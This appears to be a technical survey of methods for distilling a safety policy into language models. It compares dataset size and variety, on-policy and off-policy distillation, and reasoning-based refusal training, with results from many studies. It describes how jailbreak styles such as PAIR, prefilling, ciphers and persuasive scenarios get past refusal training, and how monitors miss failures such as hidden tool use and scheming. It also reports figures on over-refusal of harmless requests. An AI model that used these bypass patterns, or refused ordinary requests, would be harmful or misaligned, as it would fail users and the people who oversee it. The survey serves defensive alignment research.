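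Selection did help with a smaller set of 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, where the average unsafe rate was 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for random choice. Choosing prompts to cover as few safety features as possible gave 13.2%, hardly worse than random. That set should have done clearly worse if feature coverage alone explained the gain. The per-word rule also favors short, direct requests, which may account for part of the benefit.

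The method for identifying safety features mattered more for the harmless half. Li and colleagues had a language model label the features from their descriptions instead of using the score, then rebuilt both halves. Unsafe answers hardly changed, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1% for Llama and from 15.9% to 18.8% for Qwen.

The random and full versions of the older datasets give the cleanest comparison of size in the table. Going from 2,400 to all 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples lowered the unsafe rate by 0.3 points for Llama and 2.3 points for Qwen. Over-refusal fell slightly for Llama and rose by 5 points for Qwen. The full version of WildJailbreak, about half of which is harmless, caused less over-refusal than the random version in both models. So a larger dataset doesn't have to increase a student's over-refusal if its harmless part grows too.

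Training on a small set also takes much less compute. Li and colleagues used about one GPU-hour to train on theirs, and estimate that the WildJailbreak pipeline takes 289. This matters to a developer who revises the policy often, although writing and checking the examples may cost more than the training.

### Evidence that variety helps, and evidence that it doesn't

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gives some of the best evidence for variety. In its method, the model drafts an answer in its reasoning and checks the draft for safety before replying. A Qwen model became robust after training on only 500 examples. But a student trained on several families of attack resisted two unseen ones, TAP and ReNeLLM, better than a student trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples alone. The more varied set was also larger, though, because the researchers made the narrower one by leaving examples out.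 And TAP extends PAIR, one of the families in the varied set, so it wasn't entirely new to that student.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, controlled more carefully for similarity between training and test data. They studied monitors, which are separate models that read conversations and flag failures. They trained a monitor on ordinary safe and unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, and an assistant that hides its use of tools. With the threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations, the monitor caught 39% of the failures on average and none of the insecure code.

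Feng and colleagues then added some of the seven kinds of failure to the training data. If a monitor trained on six kinds detects the seventh, it might have learned a general idea of misbehavior, or one of the six might resemble the seventh. To separate these explanations, they also trained six monitors, each on the original data plus one kind of failure, and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. Resemblance between kinds would help these monitors too, but none of them is trained on all six kinds together.

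The single monitor trained on all six kinds did much better than this combination of six monitors at detecting hidden tool use and scheming, and about equally well on most of the other failures. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of variety, because six monitors that each have a 1% false-alarm rate can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single monitor flags only 1%. Even so, broad training data clearly didn't produce a reliable detector of new failures. A student's task is probably no easier, because it has to write good answers as well as recognize bad ones.

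Varied prompts also don't guarantee varied answers, and it is the answers that the loss directly trains the student to produce. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three safety datasets reuse the same wording. WildJailbreak's prompts draw on thousands of tactics, yet only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in its answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. A model can fit many such examples by learning a few stock refusal phrases.

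Liu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% when safety data made up 10% of the set and 84% when it made up 40%. The starting figure is strangely high for a model trained without safety data, so the increase is more informative than the levels. They didn't hold the prompts fixed while varying the answers, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from repetitive wording.

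In context distillation, the teacher can write more specific answers because it has the policy in context. For the address script, it could explain the privacy problem and offer to clean the list of names without looking anyone up. A developer can check whether the answers are specific by counting how many share the same opening sentence.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from using "variety" to mean different things. In Egida, it means more subject areas or more attack styles. The monitor study varies the kind of misbehavior, and the 4.8% figure above concerns variety in the wording of answers. A student model could need one kind of variety much more than the others.

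The benefit of adding variety also depends on how varied the examples already are. In the experiments described earlier, adding disguised requests to direct ones helped a lot in WildJailbreak, while mixing several disguises instead of using one helped less in TRIDENT. In Egida, using twelve styles brought no significant gain over using fewer. These results fit a pattern of diminishing returns, in which the first examples of a new kind help a lot and the tenth kind of disguise adds little. For the privacy clause, the first fifty code prompts would then help far more than another fifty rewordings of "Where does this person live?"

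Prompts that look different to a person can also produce nearly the same activity inside a model. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activity they produced in a middle layer of Mistral 7B. The activity produced by attacks from different papers overlapped heavily. The researchers then chose training prompts by repeatedly adding the one whose activity was farthest from that of the prompts already chosen.

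Choosing attack prompts by internal distance produced more refusals than choosing them at random at every size tested, from 50 to 100 prompts. But the number of prompts mattered far more than how they were chosen. On 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks, going from 50 to 100 random prompts raised explicit refusals from 125 to 461, and choosing the 100 prompts by internal distance raised them only to 498. Kang and colleagues don't report over-refusal, so some of these refusals may reflect general caution.

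It's also difficult to add examples without adding variety. Each new Egida prompt brings another request or another combination of request and style. To measure the effect of volume alone, researchers would have to add close rewordings of the same prompts, and nobody would build a real training set that way. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues find that volume matters more, but they are partly comparing variety in requests with variety in labeled styles.

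The distance between training and test prompts also affects the results. Egida's held-out areas are fairly close to its training areas. Training includes bioterrorism and testing includes biological weapons, and one of the nine test styles belongs to the same family as two of the training styles. Less is Safer has its largest advantage over the full WildJailbreak set on FalseReject, a benchmark whose construction method inspired Less is Safer's own harmless prompts. Without FalseReject, the ranking reverses for the Llama model, with average over-refusal of 32.0% for Less is Safer and 23.5% for WildJailbreak. For the Qwen model, Less is Safer still does better, at 17.6% against 21.5%.

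*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that new safety data can greatly change which prompts break a model on one source of jailbreaks while having little effect on another. The study correlates two models' patterns of weakness across prompts, with 1 meaning identical patterns. Models from separate runs of one recipe had a correlation of 0.85 on WildJailbreak prompts and 0.77 on human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. When the run was kept fixed and the safety data changed, the correlation was 0.39 on WildJailbreak and 0.82 on HarmBench. This is probably because the original safety data, from the open Tülu 3 recipe, draws on WildJailbreak. The study tested one recipe and one replacement dataset, and the researchers decided to split the results by source only after seeing them.

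The last difference is the models' earlier training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started from models that had already had safety training, including preference training, so a few attack styles may have been enough to extend existing safe behavior. Jiang and colleagues' WildJailbreak student started from a base model and general data with the refusals removed. Model size has a similar effect. STAR-1 improved safety by 54.5 percentage points in its smallest model and by 27.7 in its largest, which was safer before training.

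The main reason to be careful with a figure like 2,000 is that most models have already learned enough about poison and fraud from their training data to recognize a harmful request, so a few examples can teach them to act on that knowledge. A clause that forbids inferring people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medicine and safety, is more arbitrary. None of these studies measured how many examples such a clause needs, and 2,000 examples split evenly over twelve clauses would provide only about 167 per clause, including examples of permitted requests.

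### Growing the set in steps

Since the right size depends on the policy and the model, a developer has to measure it. Training on a few thousand examples costs little, so this is practical:

1. Before any training, set aside the test prompts. Keep out whole combinations, such as privacy requests as code in Portuguese, along with a few attack styles and some permitted requests close to each clause. A random sample of the training prompts would mostly test memory.
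2. Build nested sets of, say, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Each set contains the previous one and has the same proportions of clauses, formats and harmless prompts, so that only the size changes.
3. Train a student on each set from the same starting model, with the same settings. Repeat at least one size with another random seed to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. For every student, record the share of forbidden requests that it answers harmfully and the share of permitted requests that it refuses, for each clause and format.
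5. Stop adding examples of every kind when doubling the set no longer improves the held-out results by more than chance would explain.

The number of test prompts limits how small a change step 5 can detect. If a student fails on a share $p$ of $n$ test prompts, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 400 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two students, it is about 2.1 points if the errors are independent, so a drop of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. If a clause has only 20 test prompts, the test can detect only very large changes for that clause.

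The two curves also show which examples to add. If harmful answers keep falling while over-refusal rises, the set needs more boundary pairs, and stopping early would leave fixable failures in place. If both rates level off but one format still fails, the developer should add examples of that format. Suppose that at 2,000 examples the student handles 97% of the direct privacy questions but only 60% of the address scripts. Another 2,000 examples in the same proportions would mostly cover requests it already handles well. A better test is to train two more students from the same starting point, one with 200 extra code prompts and one with 200 extra prompts from the general mixture, and compare them on code prompts that neither has seen.

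Adding more examples of the same kind won't fix some failures. Against some attacks, refusal training even becomes less effective as the data grows, which is another reason to test at every dataset size instead of only the largest. If extra code prompts don't improve the model's behavior on the address script, the developer should examine the teacher's answers to those prompts and the training method before doubling the set again.

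## Training on the teacher's answers or on the student's own

Each token in a model's answer depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Training coverage therefore includes the partial answers the student was trained to continue, as well as the prompts.

Suppose the prompt set does include the address script. With the privacy clause in its context, the teacher opens with "I can tidy the list of names, but I won't add home addresses", and the student learns to continue from that opening. But in use, the student opens one time in ten with "Sure, here's the finished script". No teacher answer began that way, so the student was never trained on what should come next, and it will most likely go on to write the script.

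Researchers call training on the teacher's text off-policy, and training on the student's own text on-policy. (The word "policy" here comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a model's way of choosing its next step. It has nothing to do with the written safety policy.)

### How errors compound

The problem predates chatbots. A driving program that copies a careful human is trained only on views from the middle of the lane, so it has no example to follow after drifting toward the edge. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a learner errs with probability $e$ per step in the expert's situations, its total error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $eT^2$. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that the growth falls to $eT$ when the learner trains on the situations it reaches itself and the expert supplies the right action for each, provided that the learner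 can recover from a single mistake with little further error.

Take an error rate of one in a thousand. If the first error makes every later token wrong as well, the expected number of wrong tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right] \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}.$$

That comes to about 4.9 wrong tokens in a 100-token answer and 18.8 in a 200-token answer, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A learner that recovers after each error averages 0.1 and 0.2 wrong tokens at those lengths.

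The squared growth is a worst case. Most odd word choices don't derail an answer, whereas "Sure, here's the finished script" probably does. The two results also measure $e$ in different places, the first on the expert's path and the second on the learner's own, where errors may be more common. (Long conversations give a student many more chances to drift.)

### On-policy context distillation

The loss from the first section can be split by token. With $y_{<t}$ for the part of an answer before token $t$, it becomes

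$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid c, x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Every partial answer $y_{<t}$ in it comes from the teacher. Ye and colleagues use this loss instead:

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

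The student now writes $y$, and the two distributions have swapped places inside the divergence. The original order, called forward KL, penalizes the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalizes it for writing things that the teacher considers unlikely. One training step works as follows:

1. The student reads a prompt without the policy and writes a complete answer.
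2. The teacher reads the policy, the prompt and the student's answer. At each position it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The training program computes the reverse KL at each position, using only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely.
4. It averages these values and adjusts the student's weights.
5. The changed student writes new answers to the next batch of prompts.

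If the student writes "Sure, here's the finished script", the teacher can still assign a high probability to "Actually, I shouldn't add the addresses" as the next sentence, and the student learns to correct itself at that point.

Ye and colleagues tested the method with a safety system prompt, but the task was to judge whether a text was offensive or hateful, not to decline harmful requests. They trained the student for 50 steps of 128 prompts each, with a frozen teacher the same size as the student, and tested it on 500 held-out texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

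| Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of student beat the prompted model and differ little from each other. An accuracy near 78% on 500 texts has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Ye and colleagues also averaged the three checkpoints with the best test accuracy, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

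The students differed more clearly in what they forgot. After distillation of the safety prompt into a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the on-policy student answered medical questions about as well as before, while the off-policy student did about 4 points worse. In another experiment, training on a text-based navigation game lowered the score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, from 67.3 to 65.1 off-policy and to 67.1 on-policy. After training on mathematics, the two students differed by only half a point. These tests, which Ye and colleagues call out-of-distribution, measure whether the student kept its other skills, not whether it applies the distilled prompt to unusual inputs.

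The teacher should probably stay frozen. When Ye and colleagues updated it along with the student, accuracy on the medical task was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% when they kept it frozen.

In another variant of on-policy training, the teacher writes short continuations of the student's partial answers, and the student trains on these as ordinary text. This was the strongest version in the experiments of *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), where one-step supervision collapsed. Training on continuations requires only the teacher's words, so it would suit a developer without access to the teacher's probabilities.

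### OPSA: hidden instructions for harmful and harmless prompts

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* applies the idea to refusals in a method called OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is given a hidden instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction labels the request as harmful and allows the teacher only to refuse. For harmless prompts, it labels the request as safe and requires the teacher to answer without disclaimers.

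The researchers trained five reasoning models on SafeChain's prompts and compared them with off-policy students trained by the ThinkSafe method, in which the model writes its refusals in advance. In the table, "harmful" is the average percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and "over-refusal" is the average percentage of refusals on XSTest and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

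| Model | Harmful, off-policy | Harmful, on-policy | Over-refusal, off-policy | Over-refusal, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

On-policy training also raised the average score on mathematics, science and coding tests by 3 points. It improved both safety measures in three of the five models. In Qwen3 1.7B it cut harmful answers sharply but more than doubled over-refusal.

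OPSA differed from off-policy training in more than which model wrote the training answers. It also added the instruction for harmless prompts, dropped the filter and used an even mixture of forward and reverse KL. The direction of the divergence doesn't explain the gain, at least in Qwen3 0.6B. On-policy training of that model with forward KL alone gave 11.8% harmful answers and 10.3% over-refusal, both lower than the off-policy student's rates.

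Prefilling attacks directly test how a model continues a partial answer, because the attacker writes the answer's first words, such as an agreement to help. Off-policy students gave in to between 0.2% and 14.3% of these attacks and on-policy students to between 0% and 3.6%, with the on-policy student doing better for all five models. This fits another of the study's findings. On 500 answers to harmful requests, the gap between the instructed teacher and the untrained model was largest in the first ten tokens and shrank after about thirty. On-policy training closed more of this early gap than off-policy training did.

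SafeChain took its prompts from WildJailbreak, so the two WildJailbreak tests resemble the training data. HarmBench and StrongREJECT come from elsewhere but mostly contain direct requests about familiar harms. The prefilled openings and PAIR's repeatedly revised attacks were the inputs least like the training prompts. In three of the five models, the on-policy students did worse than the off-policy ones against PAIR. Training a student on its own partial answers seems to help it recover from a bad start, but doesn't seem to reliably help it recognize a new kind of prompt.

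The choice of hidden instruction had a large effect. The researchers measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer by the frozen model into a safe one. For Qwen3 0.6B, a mild one-sentence instruction did this for 11% of harmful requests, and the strictest instruction did it for 77.5%. After training on small sets with 96 harmful prompts, the student taught with the mild instruction gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5% for the student taught with the strictest. The strict instruction also raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts from 0.3% to 23.5%, although the researchers report no corresponding rise in over-refusal.

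A developer can run this check on a real policy before training. But OPSA's teacher has an easier task than a teacher given a policy, because its hidden instruction already states whether the prompt is harmful. If somebody labels the address script as harmless, the teacher will train the student to complete it.

### Borrowing safety from a safety-pretrained teacher

The teacher's behavior can also come from its training instead of a hidden text. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten risky web pages as safe text, refusals and educational articles before training it on them. Such models tend to stay safe when they are later trained on something else, but SafeLM is weak at general tasks.

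The student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model the same size as the teacher, SafeLM. It wrote continuations of prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM scored each token. The students also trained on ordinary and safety conversations. Shang and colleagues then trained every model on school mathematics and measured attack success before and after this training, averaged over four collections of harmful requests.

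| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2, safety conversations only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The on-policy and off-policy students were almost equally safe until the mathematics training, so a developer who tested them only before that training would have seen no reason to prefer one. The later advantage required both the special teacher and on-policy training. However, the off-policy version also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the comparison again changed two things. The on-policy student scored 48.2% on general tasks, compared with 27.4% for the teacher.

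The method also helped two larger Llama students, but less. After the mathematics training, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter student succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% without the method. For SmolLM2, the advantage disappeared when Shang and colleagues replaced a fifth or more of the mathematics data with harmful examples.

These results are weak evidence about how the student handles unfamiliar prompts. The test requests came from different collections than the training prompts, but they were mostly plain requests for familiar harms, and the safety conversations included WildJailbreak. The results instead show the effect of the student's later training, which is still useful to a developer whose customers will fine-tune the model.

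### The prompts and the teacher still set the limits

On-policy training improves coverage of partial answers only for prompts in the training set. If the set has no coding prompts in Portuguese, the student never practices recovering from a bad start on one. Sampling more answers to the same prompts is a poor substitute for adding new prompts. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the benefits grew more with the variety of problems than with the number of answers per problem, and its later experiments use one answer per problem.

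The teacher also has to apply the policy correctly, and an instruction in its context doesn't guarantee that. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers given a system prompt never to produce harmful content with teachers made safe by steering, which adds a direction associated with refusal to the model's internal activations as it writes. Averaged over seven collections of harmful requests, attack success rates were between 0.7% and 4.5% for the prompted teachers and below 0.1% for the steered ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the prompt barely lowered the rate, which was 4.6% without it.

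A short generic instruction is a poor substitute for a detailed policy, and the steered teachers were reliable only at refusing. They refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, including "Who is Larry Page?" and a question about cleaning a showerhead, so a student can't learn from their answers where the privacy clause stops applying.

SafeSteer limits the damage by training on 100 harmful prompts and applying the loss to only 50 tokens associated with refusal. Attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B. The students didn't copy the teachers' refusals of ordinary requests, but that test wasn't built around boundary cases. Li, An and colleagues also compared the two kinds of teacher rather than students trained from each, so it's still unclear which kind is better for teaching a policy with exceptions.

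How easily a student learns a teacher's mistake depends on the loss. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their answers, an error that their students almost never made. In the main comparison, all the students trained on answers they had written themselves. After 42 steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05. But over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students trained with reverse KL came to make the error as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as little as 0.11% of their answers learned it within the first 42 steps.

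This is poor protection for a safety policy. If the teacher wrongly completes the address script in a fifth of cases, an ordinary assistant probably already does so far more often, and training will lower the student's rate only toward the teacher's 20%. An off-policy pipeline can have a judge reject the teacher's bad answers, but on-policy training produces no finished teacher answer to reject. Before training on-policy, a developer should therefore have the teacher write several complete answers to a sample of prompts from each cell of the grid, and check them against the clause. One answer per prompt isn't enough. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the error that Qwen3 students inherited appeared only in sampled answers, not in tests that always took the most probable token.

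### Behaviors the student never produces

Slow transfer becomes a problem when the rare behavior is the one the developer wants. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of some choice and $p$ the student's, and write $\text{logit}(p)$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Apart from a shared constant, Li, Jiang and colleagues' approximation for the push on the student at that choice is

$$p(1-p)\big(\text{logit}(q)-\text{logit}(p)\big) \text{ for reverse KL}, \qquad q-p \text{ for forward KL}.$$

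For $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, these are about 0.004 and 0.2, so the push is initially roughly fifty times weaker under reverse KL. The formula predicted the direction of their results well but not the speed. Forward KL doesn't completely solve the problem either, because the behavior may depend on an opening that the student never writes.

When a student is trained on its own answers, the teacher can only reward behavior that appears in them. This rarely affects refusals, since most chat models already refuse some requests. But suppose the privacy clause also requires the model to mention a particular tracing service to anyone looking for a missing relative. If the student never names the service, the teacher can't reward it for doing so.

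*EDGE-OPD* (Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this failure from an attempt to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to call itself "EdgeRunner AI". The teacher's prompt included a paragraph giving that name, and the student generated its answers without the paragraph. After 100 steps of ordinary on-policy training, the student never used the name.

Their remedy is guided sampling. For half of the training answers, the student also reads the hidden paragraph while it writes, so the name appears. The training program then removes the paragraph from the student's context and trains it to give those same words a higher probability on the bare prompt. With $\rho$ for the guided share, the answers come from

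$$y \sim \rho\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x) + (1-\rho)\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \rho = 0.5.$$

Every guided version learned the name, and at its best checkpoint gave it in 52% to 67% of answers to questions about its identity. The full method also skips tokens that the paragraph doesn't make more likely, to avoid teaching side effects such as a shorter style. This filter didn't improve use of the name, and the differences in math scores were too small to show that it protected other skills.

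A name is one fixed phrase, and Lazaridis and colleagues didn't test a safety policy. Guided sampling would put the right words about the tracing service into some of the student's answers, but only if the student follows the clause when the clause is in its prompt. If it doesn't, the obvious first step is a round of off-policy training on the teacher's answers, so that on-policy training can start from a student that at least sometimes names the service. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on teachers' answers passed on even the list error at close to the teachers' rate.

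## Training answers that reason from the policy

A teacher model can answer a harmful request with a stock refusal, or it can first work out why the request breaks the policy. Deliberative alignment, described earlier, keeps that reasoning in the training data. To test whether this helps on unfamiliar requests, several groups have trained students on the same prompts with different answers. Students trained on answers that include reasoning are usually safer than those trained on bare refusals, though it's less clear whether the reasoning they write when deployed makes them safer.

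### Safe answers that the student rarely gives

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, first asked whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests is able to refuse disguised ones. They trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on requests in four disguises that weren't in the training data. "Jailbreak Chat" uses templates that internet users share, "Self Cipher" pretends that the conversation is in code, "Past Tense" asks how people used to do something, and "Persuasive Attack" builds a fictional or simulated scenario around the request.

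The 8B model answered 3.5% of the plain requests harmfully, but between 45.5% and 92% of the disguised ones. Each prompt got one answer, generated by always taking the most probable token. Best-of-N sampling instead draws $N$ answers at random and keeps the safest, so an attack succeeds only if all $N$ are harmful. If $q(x)$ is the chance that one sampled answer to prompt $x$ is harmful, the expected attack success rate is $\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)^N]$.

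With eight samples, the 8B model's failure rate fell from 45.5% to 20.5% on Jailbreak Chat and from 92% to 64% on Persuasive Attack. With 64 samples, the rates fell to 5% and 32%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, but that refusal training doesn't reliably teach it to use that knowledge.

This helps diagnose the problem, but a developer couldn't deploy it as a defense. It needs a judge to pick the safe answer, and a judge good enough to do that could simply block the harmful ones. An attacker can also resample and keep the worst answer. The figures for large $N$ probably exaggerate the model's knowledge too. A judge that wrongly passed 2% of harmful answers at random would pass at least one of 64 about 73% of the time, but at least one of eight only 15% of the time. The halving on Jailbreak Chat, which took eight samples, is therefore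 better evidence of what the model knows.

Pathmanathan and Huang choose among eight answers without an external judge by keeping the answer whose internal representation differs most from the one in the original, undistilled model. This reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, averaged over their student models, but also lowered scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The students had all trained on reasoning, so such training doesn't fully remove the inconsistency either.

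### Distance from the training prompts, and shortcuts

Wang and colleagues explain the failures with a standard result from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and meet another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $d$ is the distance between training and test prompts as the model represents them internally, and $\lambda$ is the constant error that this kind of model can't avoid. If we take the 3.5% on plain requests as the training error, $d$ and $\lambda$ must add up to at least 88.5 percentage points on Persuasive Attack. More prompts of the same kind mainly reduce the training error, which is already close to zero.

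The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a model may still do well on distant prompts. Wang and colleagues plot the model's internal activity in two dimensions but don't calculate the distance. In the plots, plain harmful requests lie apart from helpful ones, while disguised requests mix with the helpful ones. This fits the explanation, but neither the plots nor the inequality shows which training answers would bring the disguised requests closer to the plain harmful ones.

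The proposed cause is shortcut learning. A stock refusal is so easy to learn that the student can fit the training data by responding to surface cues, without using its knowledge of harm. Xue and colleagues' harmless rewrites, described earlier, showed that the same reliance on surface cues also leads to over-refusal.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the tendency to refuse harmless questions to the refusal phrase. They took 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' data and edited the responses to contain a refusal phrase, an explanation, or both. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on both, 48% after training on the phrase alone, and 71% after training on the explanation alone. When the explanations alone named the act, such as counterfeiting money, the model answered 80%. When responses contained both, moving the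 phrase from the start to the end raised the rate from 39% to 60%. Every version complied with only 2% to 6% of plain harmful requests, so a developer can get some of the benefit by editing the answers, without any hidden reasoning.

### Safety Reasoning with Guidelines

Wang and colleagues' remedy, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (also the title of the conference version of their paper), is ordinary context distillation. GPT-4o is the teacher, and a set of guidelines takes the place of a policy. The guidelines require the teacher to work in steps, consider several approaches, criticize its own reasoning and give it a safety score between 0 and 1. One judge model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The student then trains on both the reasoning and the answer.

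The guidelines have no clauses on specific subjects such as privacy or weapons, so the student learns how to examine requests and has to supply the rules from its earlier training. The final version also requires the answer to follow from the safety score, because a student trained without that requirement sometimes scored its own reasoning at 0.0 and then gave the harmful answer. In 8B models trained on a small set, the failure rate on Jailbreak Chat was 31.5% with refusal training, 30% with step-by-step reasoning alone, 11% with self-criticism added, and 4.5% when the answer also had to follow from the safety score. Step-by-step reasoning without self-criticism therefore made little difference on that attack.

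The table shows attack success in percent. In each cell, the first number is for a small training set (800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests) and the second is for a large one (5,000 and 30,000).

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5 → 3.5 | 0.5 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 1.5 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 31.5 → 45.5 | 4.5 → 4.0 | 55.0 → 70.0 | 11.0 → 4.0 |
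| Self Cipher | 50.0 → 58.0 | 0.5 → 0.0 | 96.5 → 94.5 | 18.5 → 0.0 |
| Past Tense | 66.0 → 50.0 | 19.0 → 17.0 | 69.0 → 40.0 | 37.0 → 19.0 |
| Persuasive Attack | 84.0 → 92.0 | 72.0 → 44.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 38.0 |

The refusal-trained 8B model did worse on three of the four disguises when its training set had six times as many harmful prompts. Only the change on Jailbreak Chat is clearly larger than chance, since failures on Persuasive Attack rose only from 42 to 46 of 50 prompts. The number of ordinary requests also grew twelvefold, so the share of harmful prompts fell from 24% to 14%, which may have contributed to the worse results. The reasoning students did at least as well with the larger set on every attack, but the 8B student still failed on 44% of the Persuasive Attack prompts.

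Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with two others that train the model's internal representations directly, and both of the others defended better against Persuasive Attack. All three started from a Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. The attack succeeded 32% of the time against that model, 26% after training with their method, and 4% and 2% after the other two. Their filter kept only refusals of harmful requests, and they measured coding, mathematics and tool use but not over-refusal, so some of the improvement may be general caution.

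Their most interesting result for a policy that changes involves PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt. PAIR succeeded on 68% of requests against the 8B reasoning student. Most of the successful prompts set up a role or a scenario, so the researchers wrote a guideline about such prompts and added it to the model's context at inference. PAIR's success rate then fell to 14% against the 8B student, and from 58% to 4% against the 70B student. With the same guideline, the rate stayed at 96% against the refusal-trained 8B model and fell only from 94% to 84% against the refusal-trained 70B model.

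The reasoning students could use a new instruction that the refusal students mostly ignored. But the researchers wrote the instruction after reading the successful attacks and supplied it in the context, which distillation is supposed to make unnecessary. They didn't try the obvious next step of adding it to the teacher's context, regenerating the answers to the old prompts, and retraining the students.

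### Other comparisons on the same prompts

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye et al., 2025) compared the effects of training on different kinds of answers to the same pool of harmful questions, which were placed in jailbreak templates. Each training set had 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over plain requests, persuasive rewrites and PAIR. The first, second and fourth models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

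| Training answers | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Bare refusal | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| Long reasoning, improved instruction | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Short reasoning | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Checklist of eight harms | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

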